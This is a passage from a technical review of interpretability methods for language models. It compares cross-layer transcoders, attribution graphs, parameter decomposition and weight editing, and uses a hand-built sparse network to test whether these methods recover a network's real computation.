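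The local replacement model is useful because freezing makes the input to each feature a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an *attribution graph* for the prompt and prune it to a readable size. Nothing leads into an error term, so tracing stops wherever one appears. When they gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals, error terms made up almost all of the graph at the scrambled words, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

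Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't show why the network moved information between tokens, only which information it moved. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens after "(b)", but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

### Why the cross-layer graphs score higher

The replacement score, which Shabalin and Piotrowski also used, counts only influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term. The completeness score is more lenient and measures the share of each important node's direct input that comes from features or tokens. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate both scores with the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.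 The per-layer transcoders scored almost the same for completeness, 0.78, but only 0.37 for replacement.

Path length can account for nearly all of this gap. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If 80% of the influence stays out of error terms at each step, 0.8^2.3, or about 0.60, remains after 2.3 steps. At 78% per step, about 0.40 remains after 3.7 steps. This calculation is rough because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts, but the results are close to the measured values.

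A CLT can therefore get a higher replacement score just by taking fewer steps. Leaving out steps is an improvement if they repeated one concept and a mistake if they were separate steps of the computation, but the score can rise in either case.

Ameisen and colleagues saw this risk in their own example. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. They write that if the target network really works as the per-layer graph shows, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

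### Changing features and watching the effects

Interventions can test a graph in a way the exact match can't. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the target network on 20 prompts and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72.

That figure supports the graphs, with two qualifications. It ignores the direction of each effect, so an effect of the right size counts in the graph's favour even if it has the wrong sign. Some of the agreement is also nearly automatic, because attention stayed frozen during the ablations and one feature's direct effect on another therefore follows from fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the indirect effects are the informative ones. If a graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A will lower B almost by construction, so the test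 is whether C also falls.

In perturbation tests by Ameisen and colleagues, the effects in the target model and the local replacement model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after the change. In later layers, the directions of the effects gradually diverged, and the replacement model could get their size badly wrong. They suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. When a change increases the norm of the residual stream, the target model divides by a larger scale, but the local replacement model still divides by the original one.

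CLTs with bigger dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs better, but their responses to perturbation were slightly less faithful in direction and worse in size. Choosing between CLTs by reconstruction error alone could therefore favor the less faithful one. Per-layer transcoders were about as faithful as CLTs in direction. Their squared error was smaller after one layer but grew a little faster over the next several.

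In the case studies, such tests support the rough outline of the circuits better than the details. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as it would if the model now added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the tens. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into either number. They often had to push features to the negative of their original values to get a clear effect, and they usually reported the range of layers where the effect was largest.

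Mazur and colleagues tested whether an attribution graph's connections are more useful than knowing which features tend to be active together. FLUX often ignores a request for an unusual colour, for example drawing a red stop sign when asked for a white one. They suppressed a feature for red along with three companion features, chosen either from the graph or by how often they were active together with the red feature. Suppressing the companions chosen from the graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images, against 76.7% for those chosen by co-activation, a difference that was not statistically significant. It also destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images against 21.7%, but when a vision-language model judged the same images, this advantage shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer significant. The connections may add something here, but the evidence is thin.

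### A network whose second step disappears

In a real language model nobody knows the true circuit, so a skipped step is hard to prove. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper by Lange and others, gets around this with a network whose weights they set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

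e = ReLU(a − b − 1),  f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1),  h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are true and b and d are false, then e = 1 and g = 1, so i = 1. If c is also false, g and i are both 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

Lange's group trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure, none of its second-layer features were active. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table that wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The CLT's circuit therefore runs directly from the inputs to i. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network recovered the real second step, which depends only on e, f, g and h.

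Olah's sorting argument doesn't cover this case, because the CLT has the right contents after both steps. But it computes the second set from the original inputs instead of from the first set. It would still count as perfectly faithful by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. An intervention reveals the difference. In the example above, setting e to 0 in the target changes i from 1 to 0, while the CLT's answer is still 1. The CLT is missing a step that the target has, whereas the transcoder in Olah's toy model had an extra feature.

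### Why sparsity favours the shortcut

In an idealised count, a lookup table has fewer active features than a faithful copy of the network, which gives the CLT an incentive to learn one. Each of the network's five neurons is active on 4 of the 16 inputs, so a faithful copy averages 20/16, or 1.25, active features per input. In a pure lookup table, each feature recognises one input and writes the output of both layers for it. Four inputs need no feature because no neuron is active on them, so the average is 12/16, or 0.75. The trained CLT averaged about two active features per input, more than the ideal table.

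In a deeper network, the sparsity loss adds to the incentive because writing to more layers adds little to an active feature's penalty. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The joined vector has length √4 = 2, so with c · z = 1 the penalty is λ · tanh(2), or 0.96λ. Four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total penalty of 4λ · tanh(1), or 3.05λ.

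Lange's group suggests adding up the four lengths instead of joining the vectors, which would remove the discount from the square root. But the tanh would remain, and tanh(4) is just under 1, far below 3.05. This may explain why one reader who tried the change on CLTs for Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how active features were distributed over the layers. Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers. That would make long shortcuts harder and reduce the compute needed for training, but it would also split up some concepts that do persist across layers.

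### Signs of the same thing in language models

Lange's group then looked for this pattern in GPT-2 Small. In their CLT, the first layer had more than three times as many active features per token as many of the later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained jointly on the same data had about the same number of active features at every layer, so the imbalance doesn't simply come from GPT-2's activations.

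They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. With a published CLT, features in the first two layers supplied nearly all of the contribution to the top token, whereas with published per-layer transcoders the contribution built up steadily with depth. Different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in GPT-2.

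Both results could come from a harmful shortcut or from the merging that CLTs were designed to do. A CLT that recorded each amplified concept once, at its first appearance, would also have more active features in early layers and attribute more of the output to them. Lange's group acknowledges that the two cases can look identical.

Their best evidence is a single case. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT licence, a standard open-source software licence, and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph combines features for words about selling with features for present-tense verbs, along with some memorisation. In the CLT graph, early features for individual tokens lead almost directly to the answer, as if the model had looked it up.

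The verb features are not specific to the licence. They were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new texts with lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. Lange's group found no counterpart to them in the CLT.

I find this fairly convincing evidence that the CLT misses something the network can use, but it doesn't show how much the network relies on these features when it recites the real licence. The paper acknowledges that the model may use a shallow lookup, in which case the CLT would be accurate and the intermediate structure would be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

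Several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs and reproduced many of the original findings, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of open models. Their agreement doesn't settle the question either, because CLTs trained with the same penalty could all skip the same steps. Comparing CLTs with per-layer transcoders or direct interventions is more informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who introduced the method, have shifted from fully decomposing networks towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

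### If the predictions are right

This toy experiment started the LessWrong discussion about what faithfulness requires. The reader who cared only about wrong predictions asked for inputs on which the CLT gives the wrong answer, suggesting values other than +1 and −1. Lange, who had replied with the multiplication example, liked the proposed test and thought it might also work in real language models, but said that faithfulness is the stronger claim. Another reader asked whether the circuit matters when one layer is enough for the task. Lange answered that a CLT is meant to show how the original network solved the task, and this network used two steps.

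The toy network can make the disagreement more exact. Take a one-step circuit that computes i as the sum of four features, one for each choice of signs in

ReLU( ±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3 )

This one-step circuit gives the same i as the two-step network for every input between −1 and +1, not only for the 16 training inputs. Outside that range, their outputs can differ. For example, at a = b = 0, c = 1.5 and d = −1.5, the network outputs 1 and the one-step circuit outputs 0. The CLT that Lange's group trained is a different lookup table and might fail on inputs closer to the training data.

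So the one-step circuit is safe for predicting outputs when inputs are in the usual range, but not for changing the network's behaviour by editing e, because it wrongly implies that the edit will leave i unchanged.

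## Splitting the trained weights into parts that add up to the original

A cross-layer transcoder has its own weights, so it can skip a step that the target network computes. Parameter decomposition is a stricter substitution test. It splits the target's weight matrices into simple parts that must add up to the original matrices, then tests which parts the network can do without on each input. Each simplified matrix is the original with most of its contents removed. Attention, neurons and normalisation work as before, so every altered version keeps the target's architecture.

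### Rank-one parts and random masks

In the first version of the method, every part took as much memory as the whole network, which made it impractical beyond toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, used much smaller parts, called rank-one matrices:

W ≈ Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ

Part i measures how far the incoming vector x points along vᵢ and writes that multiple of uᵢ. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can also separate mechanisms in superposition. A weight-matching loss, the average squared difference between the entries of W and those of the sum, keeps the two close. The method finds out which parts matter on a given input as follows:

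1. For each part, a small learned network receives the number vᵢ · x and outputs an importance gᵢ between 0 and 1.
2. Each part gets a mask mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)rᵢ, where rᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the matrix becomes W′ = Σ mᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.
3. Training adjusts the parts and the importance networks so that the masked network's output matches the target's, while a penalty on the importances pushes them towards zero.

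A part with importance 1 always stays, because its mask is 1 whatever the random number. If a part has importance 0, its mask can take any value, so the output has to stay about the same however much of the part is removed. Training never changes the target's weights and, unlike the training of most transcoders, it directly minimises what a substitution test measures.

The masks are random because removing all the unimportant parts together would be too easy a test. Suppose one part adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both could get an importance of 0. But if the random masks keep 90% of the first and 20% of the second, the score shifts by 3.5. Reducing that error in training requires giving both parts higher importance or finding a better split.

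Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models this way, but they did not try the method on a language model.

### Searching for the most damaging masks

Random masks test the average case, and with thousands of parts, harmful combinations can be too rare to turn up by chance. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that after training with random masks alone, a search could still find masks that made the output worse than random guessing. Their adversarial version, VPD, includes this search in the training. It repeatedly adjusts the numbers rᵢ, keeping them between 0 and 1, to increase the KL divergence from the target's output, then trains the parts to reduce that divergence under the resulting masks.

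VPD also tracks the remainder, the difference between W and the sum of the parts. The remainder always has an importance of 0, so the search can remove it or leave it in. Another new penalty applies to parts that are important very often, which encourages a part that does two unrelated jobs to split in two.

The target was a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on part of The Pile. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters. Of the 38,912 parts they allowed for, about 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 per token had an importance above 0. The next table shows the loss with different masks and without the remainder. The last column shows what fraction of its training the target had completed when it had the same loss.

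| Parts kept | Loss in nats | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Target network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The second row shows that the parts add up to nearly the original network. The fourth row tests the description better because it removes every part that supposedly doesn't matter. This raises the loss by 0.22 nats compared with keeping all the parts, several times the gap that remained after researchers removed normalisation from GPT-2. Random masks do less harm because, on average, they leave the unimportant parts half on.

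Deliberately chosen masks do far more damage. The KL divergence from the target was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. Uniform guessing would give a divergence of at most 10.8.

Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but argue against requiring complete robustness. In a network with superposition, many inactive circuits each add a little noise, which mostly cancels out. An unrestricted search could remove all the circuits whose noise is negative and keep those whose noise is positive, which would change the output even if the decomposition were right. Their evaluation therefore applies the same rᵢ to every text in a batch, so that the search has to find systematic faults. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough, and suggest requiring robustness to the removals that people would actually make.

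VPD does better than transcoders when errors can build up. For a fair comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders for all four MLP layers on the network's final output. The best transcoders raised the loss by only 0.18 nats when each received the target's own activations, but by about 3 nats when they received activations carrying one another's errors. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 nats in both settings. The transcoders had been trained only on the target's own activations, whereas masking had exposed VPD's weight parts to many different conditions.

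### Six parts or 150

After "The princess lost", the target gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the parts behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and searched for new importances, as few as possible, that would preserve a high probability for "her". They did this once with the importances themselves as masks, which gave a circuit of six parts, and once with random and damaging masks, which gave 150. These are the probabilities of "her" in each circuit:

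| Circuit | Importances as masks | Random masks | Damaging masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 parts | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 parts | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts form two readable paths. Four of them detect in the first MLP layer that "princess" is female and move that information to the next word through attention in the last layer. The other two, in the third MLP layer, respond to the verb "lost" and make an object pronoun more likely. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the last part of the attention path from the original network, its top prediction became "his", so that path matters there too.

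Six parts are enough to predict "her", and they even work on "The lady lost her crown", but they leave out the parts that suppress other predictions. Turning the wrong combination of the remaining parts back on therefore destroys the result. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same fault, because researchers usually search for them without an adversary.

The larger circuit isn't a faithful copy either. It gives "her" a probability of about 1, while the target network gives it 0.586, because the search rewarded a high probability for one word instead of a match with all the target's probabilities. The small circuit's failure also depends on masks that never occur in normal use. That failure shows that six parts are not a full account, but not that all the other 144 do something important for this sentence.

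### Editing the weights by hand

If a part has a known function, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its output vector uᵢ with one that raises the score of the letter "o", so that the model would turn emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, but it also had some effect on other text.

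Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small correction to a weight matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. They call the experiment preliminary and say they picked an easy case, since the model had several parts devoted to emoticons. The result supports their label for this part, but the label could be good even if the rest of the decomposition were wrong.

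Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, made a harder prediction in a model with 12 layers and 85 million non-embedding parameters. The model had learned the usual abbreviations in "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey looked only for the parts that process these two prompts and left everything else in a remainder. On the two prompts, an adversary could remove the remainder, so the parts had to produce the answers by themselves. On ordinary text, the remainder stayed on, and training penalised parts that were needed there too.

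This gave 248 parts, some specific to one abbreviation. Removing those parts erased "np" or "pd" while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. Vigouroux and Sharkey then took two pairs of parts in one block, one pair in attention and one in the MLP layer, and swapped the output vectors within each pair, adjusting their lengths. As predicted, the model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside longer pieces of code. The KL divergence was below 0.1 on most tokens of ordinary text, and the model still predicted "np" and "pd" normally in unrelated contexts.

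The swap is better evidence of mechanistic faithfulness than the masking scores, because training never optimised for exchanged outputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey say they tried only these two pairs, so they did not pick them out of many failed attempts. But the result covers only four parts and two short memorised phrases, and they expect general knowledge to be harder to edit.

A control experiment shows why the ordinary text was necessary. A decomposition trained on the two prompts alone reproduced the answers, but removing its parts badly disrupted the model's behavior on unrelated text. The two prompts use only a few directions of the model's activations, so training did not constrain what the parts did in the other directions.

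### What the sum leaves open

Because the parts and the remainder sum to the original weights, turning them all on gives back exactly the target network. The sum also gives weight editing a clear meaning, since deleting a part subtracts it from the trained matrix. But an exact sum is little evidence that the parts are the right ones. Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example in which each training text gets its own invented set of weights, which produces the target's output on that text and is marked as important only there. One last part equals the original weights minus all the others. The sum is exact and the outputs match the target's on every training text, but the parts are a lookup table unrelated to how the network works.

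The remainder in VPD can make the sum exact, much as error terms make the local replacement model match its target. Unlike an error term, it still responds to changed inputs, and VPD's training keeps it small. In the targeted method, the remainder contains most of the network.

Masking rules out the lookup table because randomly turning on the parts for other texts adds their outputs and ruins the prediction. This also explains why VPD doesn't seem to produce extra narrow parts, as a transcoder can. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew with the space available.

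Masking may still not single out one decomposition. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, emphasise that a matrix has many decompositions and that the weights alone don't determine which one the network uses. A matrix that copies two numbers unchanged shows the problem:

[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

[1 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½]

If only one of the two numbers is nonzero at a time, the first split needs one part per input and the second needs two, so the penalty on importances favours the first. If both numbers are usually nonzero and unrelated, both splits need two parts per input, and this matrix gives no basis for choosing between them.

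In practice, decompositions vary between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated theirs from different random starts and matched each part with its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for output vectors and 0.52 for input vectors, compared with 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders. They say that there may be many equally faithful decompositions, and that they care more about faithfulness than about agreement between runs. Vigouroux and Sharkey add that some differences are harmless, because the parts of a mechanism such as the copying matrix only need to have the right sum. But they also found signs of drift in attention, where the query and key parts can change together and still match.

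### Importance and backup mechanisms

All conclusions from masking depend on the learned importances. In VPD, a single transformer predicts all of them from the target's activations at every layer and position. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to explain. The short list of important parts for each token therefore comes from a large network that nobody has interpreted. This network also uses activations from later tokens, which makes some sense because later positions may use what a part wrote earlier. Bushnaq and colleagues consider its design fairly simple for the task and expect better designs to give more accurate importances.

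An importance of 0 also doesn't prove that the target ignores a part. Suppose parts A and B can each produce the right answer alone, and the target uses both. The penalty is lower if only one of them, say A, is marked as important. A then stays on under every mask, so no mask reveals that B was left out. This is the same problem as with the two redundant inputs, except that here the target isn't retrained.

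Vigouroux and Sharkey tested for this problem with a small model trained to copy a number in two attention layers, either of which could do so alone. Their method missed many of the attention parts. They saw no clear sign of missing parts in the "np" and "pd" experiment, but they saw some signs in a decomposition for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. Such omissions matter when erasing a fact from a model, because a backup copy could survive the edit. Vigouroux and Sharkey note that parameter decomposition on all of a model's data has the same unsolved problem.

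### Cost and larger models

The targeted CSS decomposition took about 7% of the compute of the full one for the same four-layer model and found 1,638 parts. A network made only of these parts had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. The choice of data also changes the description. In that model, the "numpy" and "pandas" prompts activate at least 1,708 parts of the full decomposition, while a targeted one describes them with 77, partly because it merges parts that always occur together in the two prompts.

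VPD's developers called it "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in a LessWrong post, *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The first outside results are less encouraging. Cao and colleagues used VPD to decompose one matrix in each of three models, then asked a language model to pick out which of five texts didn't belong with a given part. It was right 37% of the time for GPT-2 Small, but only 20% for Gemma 2 2B and 22% for Qwen 3 8B, about the 20% expected from guessing. Removing parts that should affect a chosen feature was no more precise than removing random ones.

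These failures may be partly due to the settings. Cao and colleagues used the same loss weights for VPD in all three models, but Bushnaq and colleagues say the weight on importance often needs tuning for each new model. Cao and colleagues also tried adjusting that weight automatically, and report that this didn't change their conclusions.

Their own method scored 62% on Gemma and 57% on Qwen, and its edits were several times more precise than random ones. It drops the weight-matching loss, which gave mixed or negative results in their tests, and learns to reproduce the matrix's output directly, which makes it closer to a transcoder. Its parts may be easier to read and edit, but nothing requires them to add up to the trained matrix.

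Larger models may also have more mechanisms that are almost always active. One commenter on the post worried that VPD depends on each part mattering on only a few tokens, while the circuits most relevant to safety, such as those for deception, might be active on many. The reply pointed to two parts that together direct attention to the previous token and are in use on almost every token, but conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if they were all active on every token.

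## A language model with known sparse neurons as an answer key

VPD finds different parts from different random starts, and there is no list of an ordinary language model's true parts to show which run is right. Lange's group avoided this problem by setting a network's weights by hand, but that network computes a single logical formula and has never processed text. A co-trained constraint, which is a rule applied during training, can make a language model's parts easy to identify. Researchers can then apply a substitution method to the trained model and compare the parts it finds with the known ones.

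*InterpBench* (2024) used this approach to grade circuit-finding methods on 86 transformers trained to contain known circuits. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) built an answer key for methods that replace MLP layers.

### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

The Sparse Transformer has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Its training data was TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer computes:

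MLP(x) = V_out · TopK( ReLU( V_in x ) )

This is the TopK rule from transcoders, built into the network. Row i of V_in is neuron i's input vector and column i of V_out is its output vector, so the layer's output is a sum of at most K known vectors.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models, one for every combination of seven widths (256 to 16,384 neurons per layer) and five sparsity settings (K = 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit). With M for the number of neurons divided by 256, the final loss roughly follows

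L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Lowering K from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide would make up for it. Korznikov and colleagues therefore suggest that very sparse models may not have to perform worse. But the 2.3 figure is relative to the K = 64 model, which is also sparse. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer with K = 8, and the dense model with the same loss has 1,024, so the sparse model needs eight times the width to match a dense one. *TopK Language Models* (2025), which applied the same rule to selected layers, reported that a moderate increase in model size was enough to compensate.

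Very wide, very sparse layers also waste neurons. At 16,384 neurons and K = 8, 22.9% of them almost never fired, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

To measure how readable the neurons are, Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe the texts that most strongly activated each of 100 random neurons. GPT-4o-mini then used only the description to judge whether the neuron was active in 20 new examples, half of which activated it. The main model scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for the dense model with the same loss, 0.667 for a dense model with the same width, and 0.5 for guessing. Width therefore helps a little, but most of the gain comes from sparsity.

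Small groups of neurons were also enough for many predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. It kept 95% of that probability with every MLP neuron except 11 set to zero, and 20% with only those 11 set to zero. Across 16 prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left about 90% of the probability. Other neurons must be able to produce the same prediction, so even in this model a sufficient circuit can be far from complete.

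### Grading a transcoder and an SAE

Korznikov and colleagues then fitted a transcoder to the middle layer and an SAE to that layer's output. They gave both 8,192 features with 8 active per token, matching the layer's true width and sparsity. Nobody would know these values for an ordinary network. For each neuron, they found the feature whose output vector had the highest cosine similarity with the neuron's own, and averaged these similarities over all neurons.

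In the main run, the transcoder's normalised squared error was 0.01 and the SAE's was 0.038. The average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The next table gives averages over three runs, including runs with the wrong K and with two other sparsity methods. BatchTopK chooses the largest activations across a batch of tokens, and Matryoshka training requires the first features in the dictionary to work without the later ones.

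| Sparsity method | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder similarity | SAE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 8 | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, K = 4 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, K = 16 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, K = 8 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, K = 8 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder scored highest in every comparison, but it still did not recover the layer's neurons. Its cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and its input vectors matched even less well, at 0.564. The transcoder could have matched the layer perfectly by copying its weights, but training found other features that produce almost the same output. This transcoder would therefore look nearly perfect if judged only by how well it reproduces the layer's output, although many of its features are not the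 layer's neurons.

The transcoder could have reached an average similarity of 0.709 by recovering every neuron about equally badly, or by recovering 62% of them perfectly and the rest no better than chance. Chance here is a similarity of about 0.24, which is how closely the best of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions matches a given vector.

Rare neurons probably account for part of the shortfall. Neurons in this layer fire on about one token in a thousand on average, and some fire much less often. Missing a rare neuron barely raises the squared error, but the similarity score counts all neurons equally. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data with 3,200 known features of very different frequencies. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features,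 almost all of them frequent ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

The similarity score can also overstate how well the features match the known neurons. Several neurons may share the same best match, and a neuron's best input match and best output match may come from different features. Even a feature that matches closely may not fire when it should. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested SAE features that had a similarity of at least 0.90 with a known feature. In a well-trained SAE, 9% of them never fired when the known feature was present, and in a degraded one up to 77% never did.

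### Why the transcoder did better

Korznikov and colleagues find the ranking surprising because the transcoder seems to have the harder task. The SAE's input is the vector it has to produce, whereas the transcoder has to learn which inputs activate which neurons. The data also fit the SAE's assumptions exactly, since every output is a sum of at most eight vectors from a fixed dictionary. They attribute the ranking to the harder task leaving the transcoder less freedom. An SAE can rebuild the output from any convenient set of directions, but a transcoder has to reproduce the layer's behaviour across its inputs.

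The SAE may also do worse than the transcoder for a simpler reason, which is that it doesn't see the layer's input. The layer picks its active neurons by applying one matrix to that input, so a transcoder can make exactly the same choice. The SAE has to infer the choice from the output, which is the sum of eight of 8,192 overlapping vectors in 256 dimensions. Even with the correct output vectors, it might not be able to identify the eight active neurons using a single encoding matrix.

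The transcoder may also have performed best because it has the same form as the layer. Korznikov and colleagues point to the runs with the wrong K and with other sparsity methods, where the forms differ and the transcoder still performs best. These runs only partly rule out that explanation, because all of these transcoders still combine one input matrix, a sparse selection and one output matrix. Features of this form can only approximate the multiplying neurons of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

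### Compressing the sparse layer

The second experiment used the same layer to study how neurons come to respond to unrelated things. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the sparse layer (the teacher), with an error of 0.078. They then measured each student neuron's average activity when a given teacher neuron fired, and scaled these averages to sum to 1.

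For a typical teacher neuron, about 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the total, while about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of a typical student neuron's activity. One student neuron combined four unrelated patterns, including body parts after "own" and time expressions after "upon".

The figure of 150 follows almost directly from the figure of 20. If each of the 8,192 teacher neurons uses 20 of the 1,024 student neurons, then each student neuron serves 160 teacher neurons on average. The 20 is more informative, because the student could have spread each teacher neuron over its whole width. But the method measures which neurons are active together, not which student neurons perform a teacher neuron's function. When one teacher neuron fires, up to seven others fire too, and the student's response to all of them counts towards the first. This also weakens the finding that teacher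 neurons which often fire together have similar distributions over the student, because they would tend to look similar even if the student handled them separately.

The weights provide more direct evidence. For each student neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the teacher neurons' vectors, weighted by their shares in that student neuron, and compared the result with the student neuron's own vectors. The typical cosine similarity was 0.60, and 0.15 after shuffling.

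Shabalin and Piotrowski compressed a layer of an ordinary model, Gemma 3 4B, in a similar way. A student with the same design and all 10,240 neurons had an FVU of 0.023, and 72.6% of the original neurons had a counterpart in it with a similarity above 0.7 for both input and output. With an eighth of the neurons, the FVU rose only to 0.152, but just 0.9% of the original neurons had a counterpart. Strongly active neurons were the most likely to have one. So a student can reproduce most of the layer's output without most of the original neurons, and even a full-width student does not recover them all.

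### What the neurons may leave out

Using the neurons as an answer key assumes that they are the layer's actual working parts, which is true by construction. It also assumes that each neuron stands for one concept, which needs evidence. If a neuron mixes two concepts, a method that correctly separates them will score lower for doing so.

The readability score is only moderate evidence for the second claim. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs whose output vectors had to stay close to random starting directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These SAEs scored 0.88 on a similar test, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, so a high score does not require carefully learned directions. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Sparse Transformer's 0.866 because the models and test sets differ.

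Training can favour mixed neurons, which respond to several things, even under the strictest sparsity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the network predicts that token with certainty but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its loss is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires in two situations, the network always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so training favours the mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues also trained language models with only one neuron active at a time and still found mixed neurons.

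An earlier attempt to build readable neurons into a language model shows how features can escape such a constraint. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns the entries of x into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest entries taking most of the total. Multiplying x by these shares leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. This penalises spreading a concept over many neurons. It also made the models perform like ones 30–50% smaller, but adding a layer normalisation step afterwards restored performance.

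In models with up to 40 layers, human judges in a blinded comparison found a clear theme in the strongest activations of about 60% of neurons, up from 35%. In the largest model, which had 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

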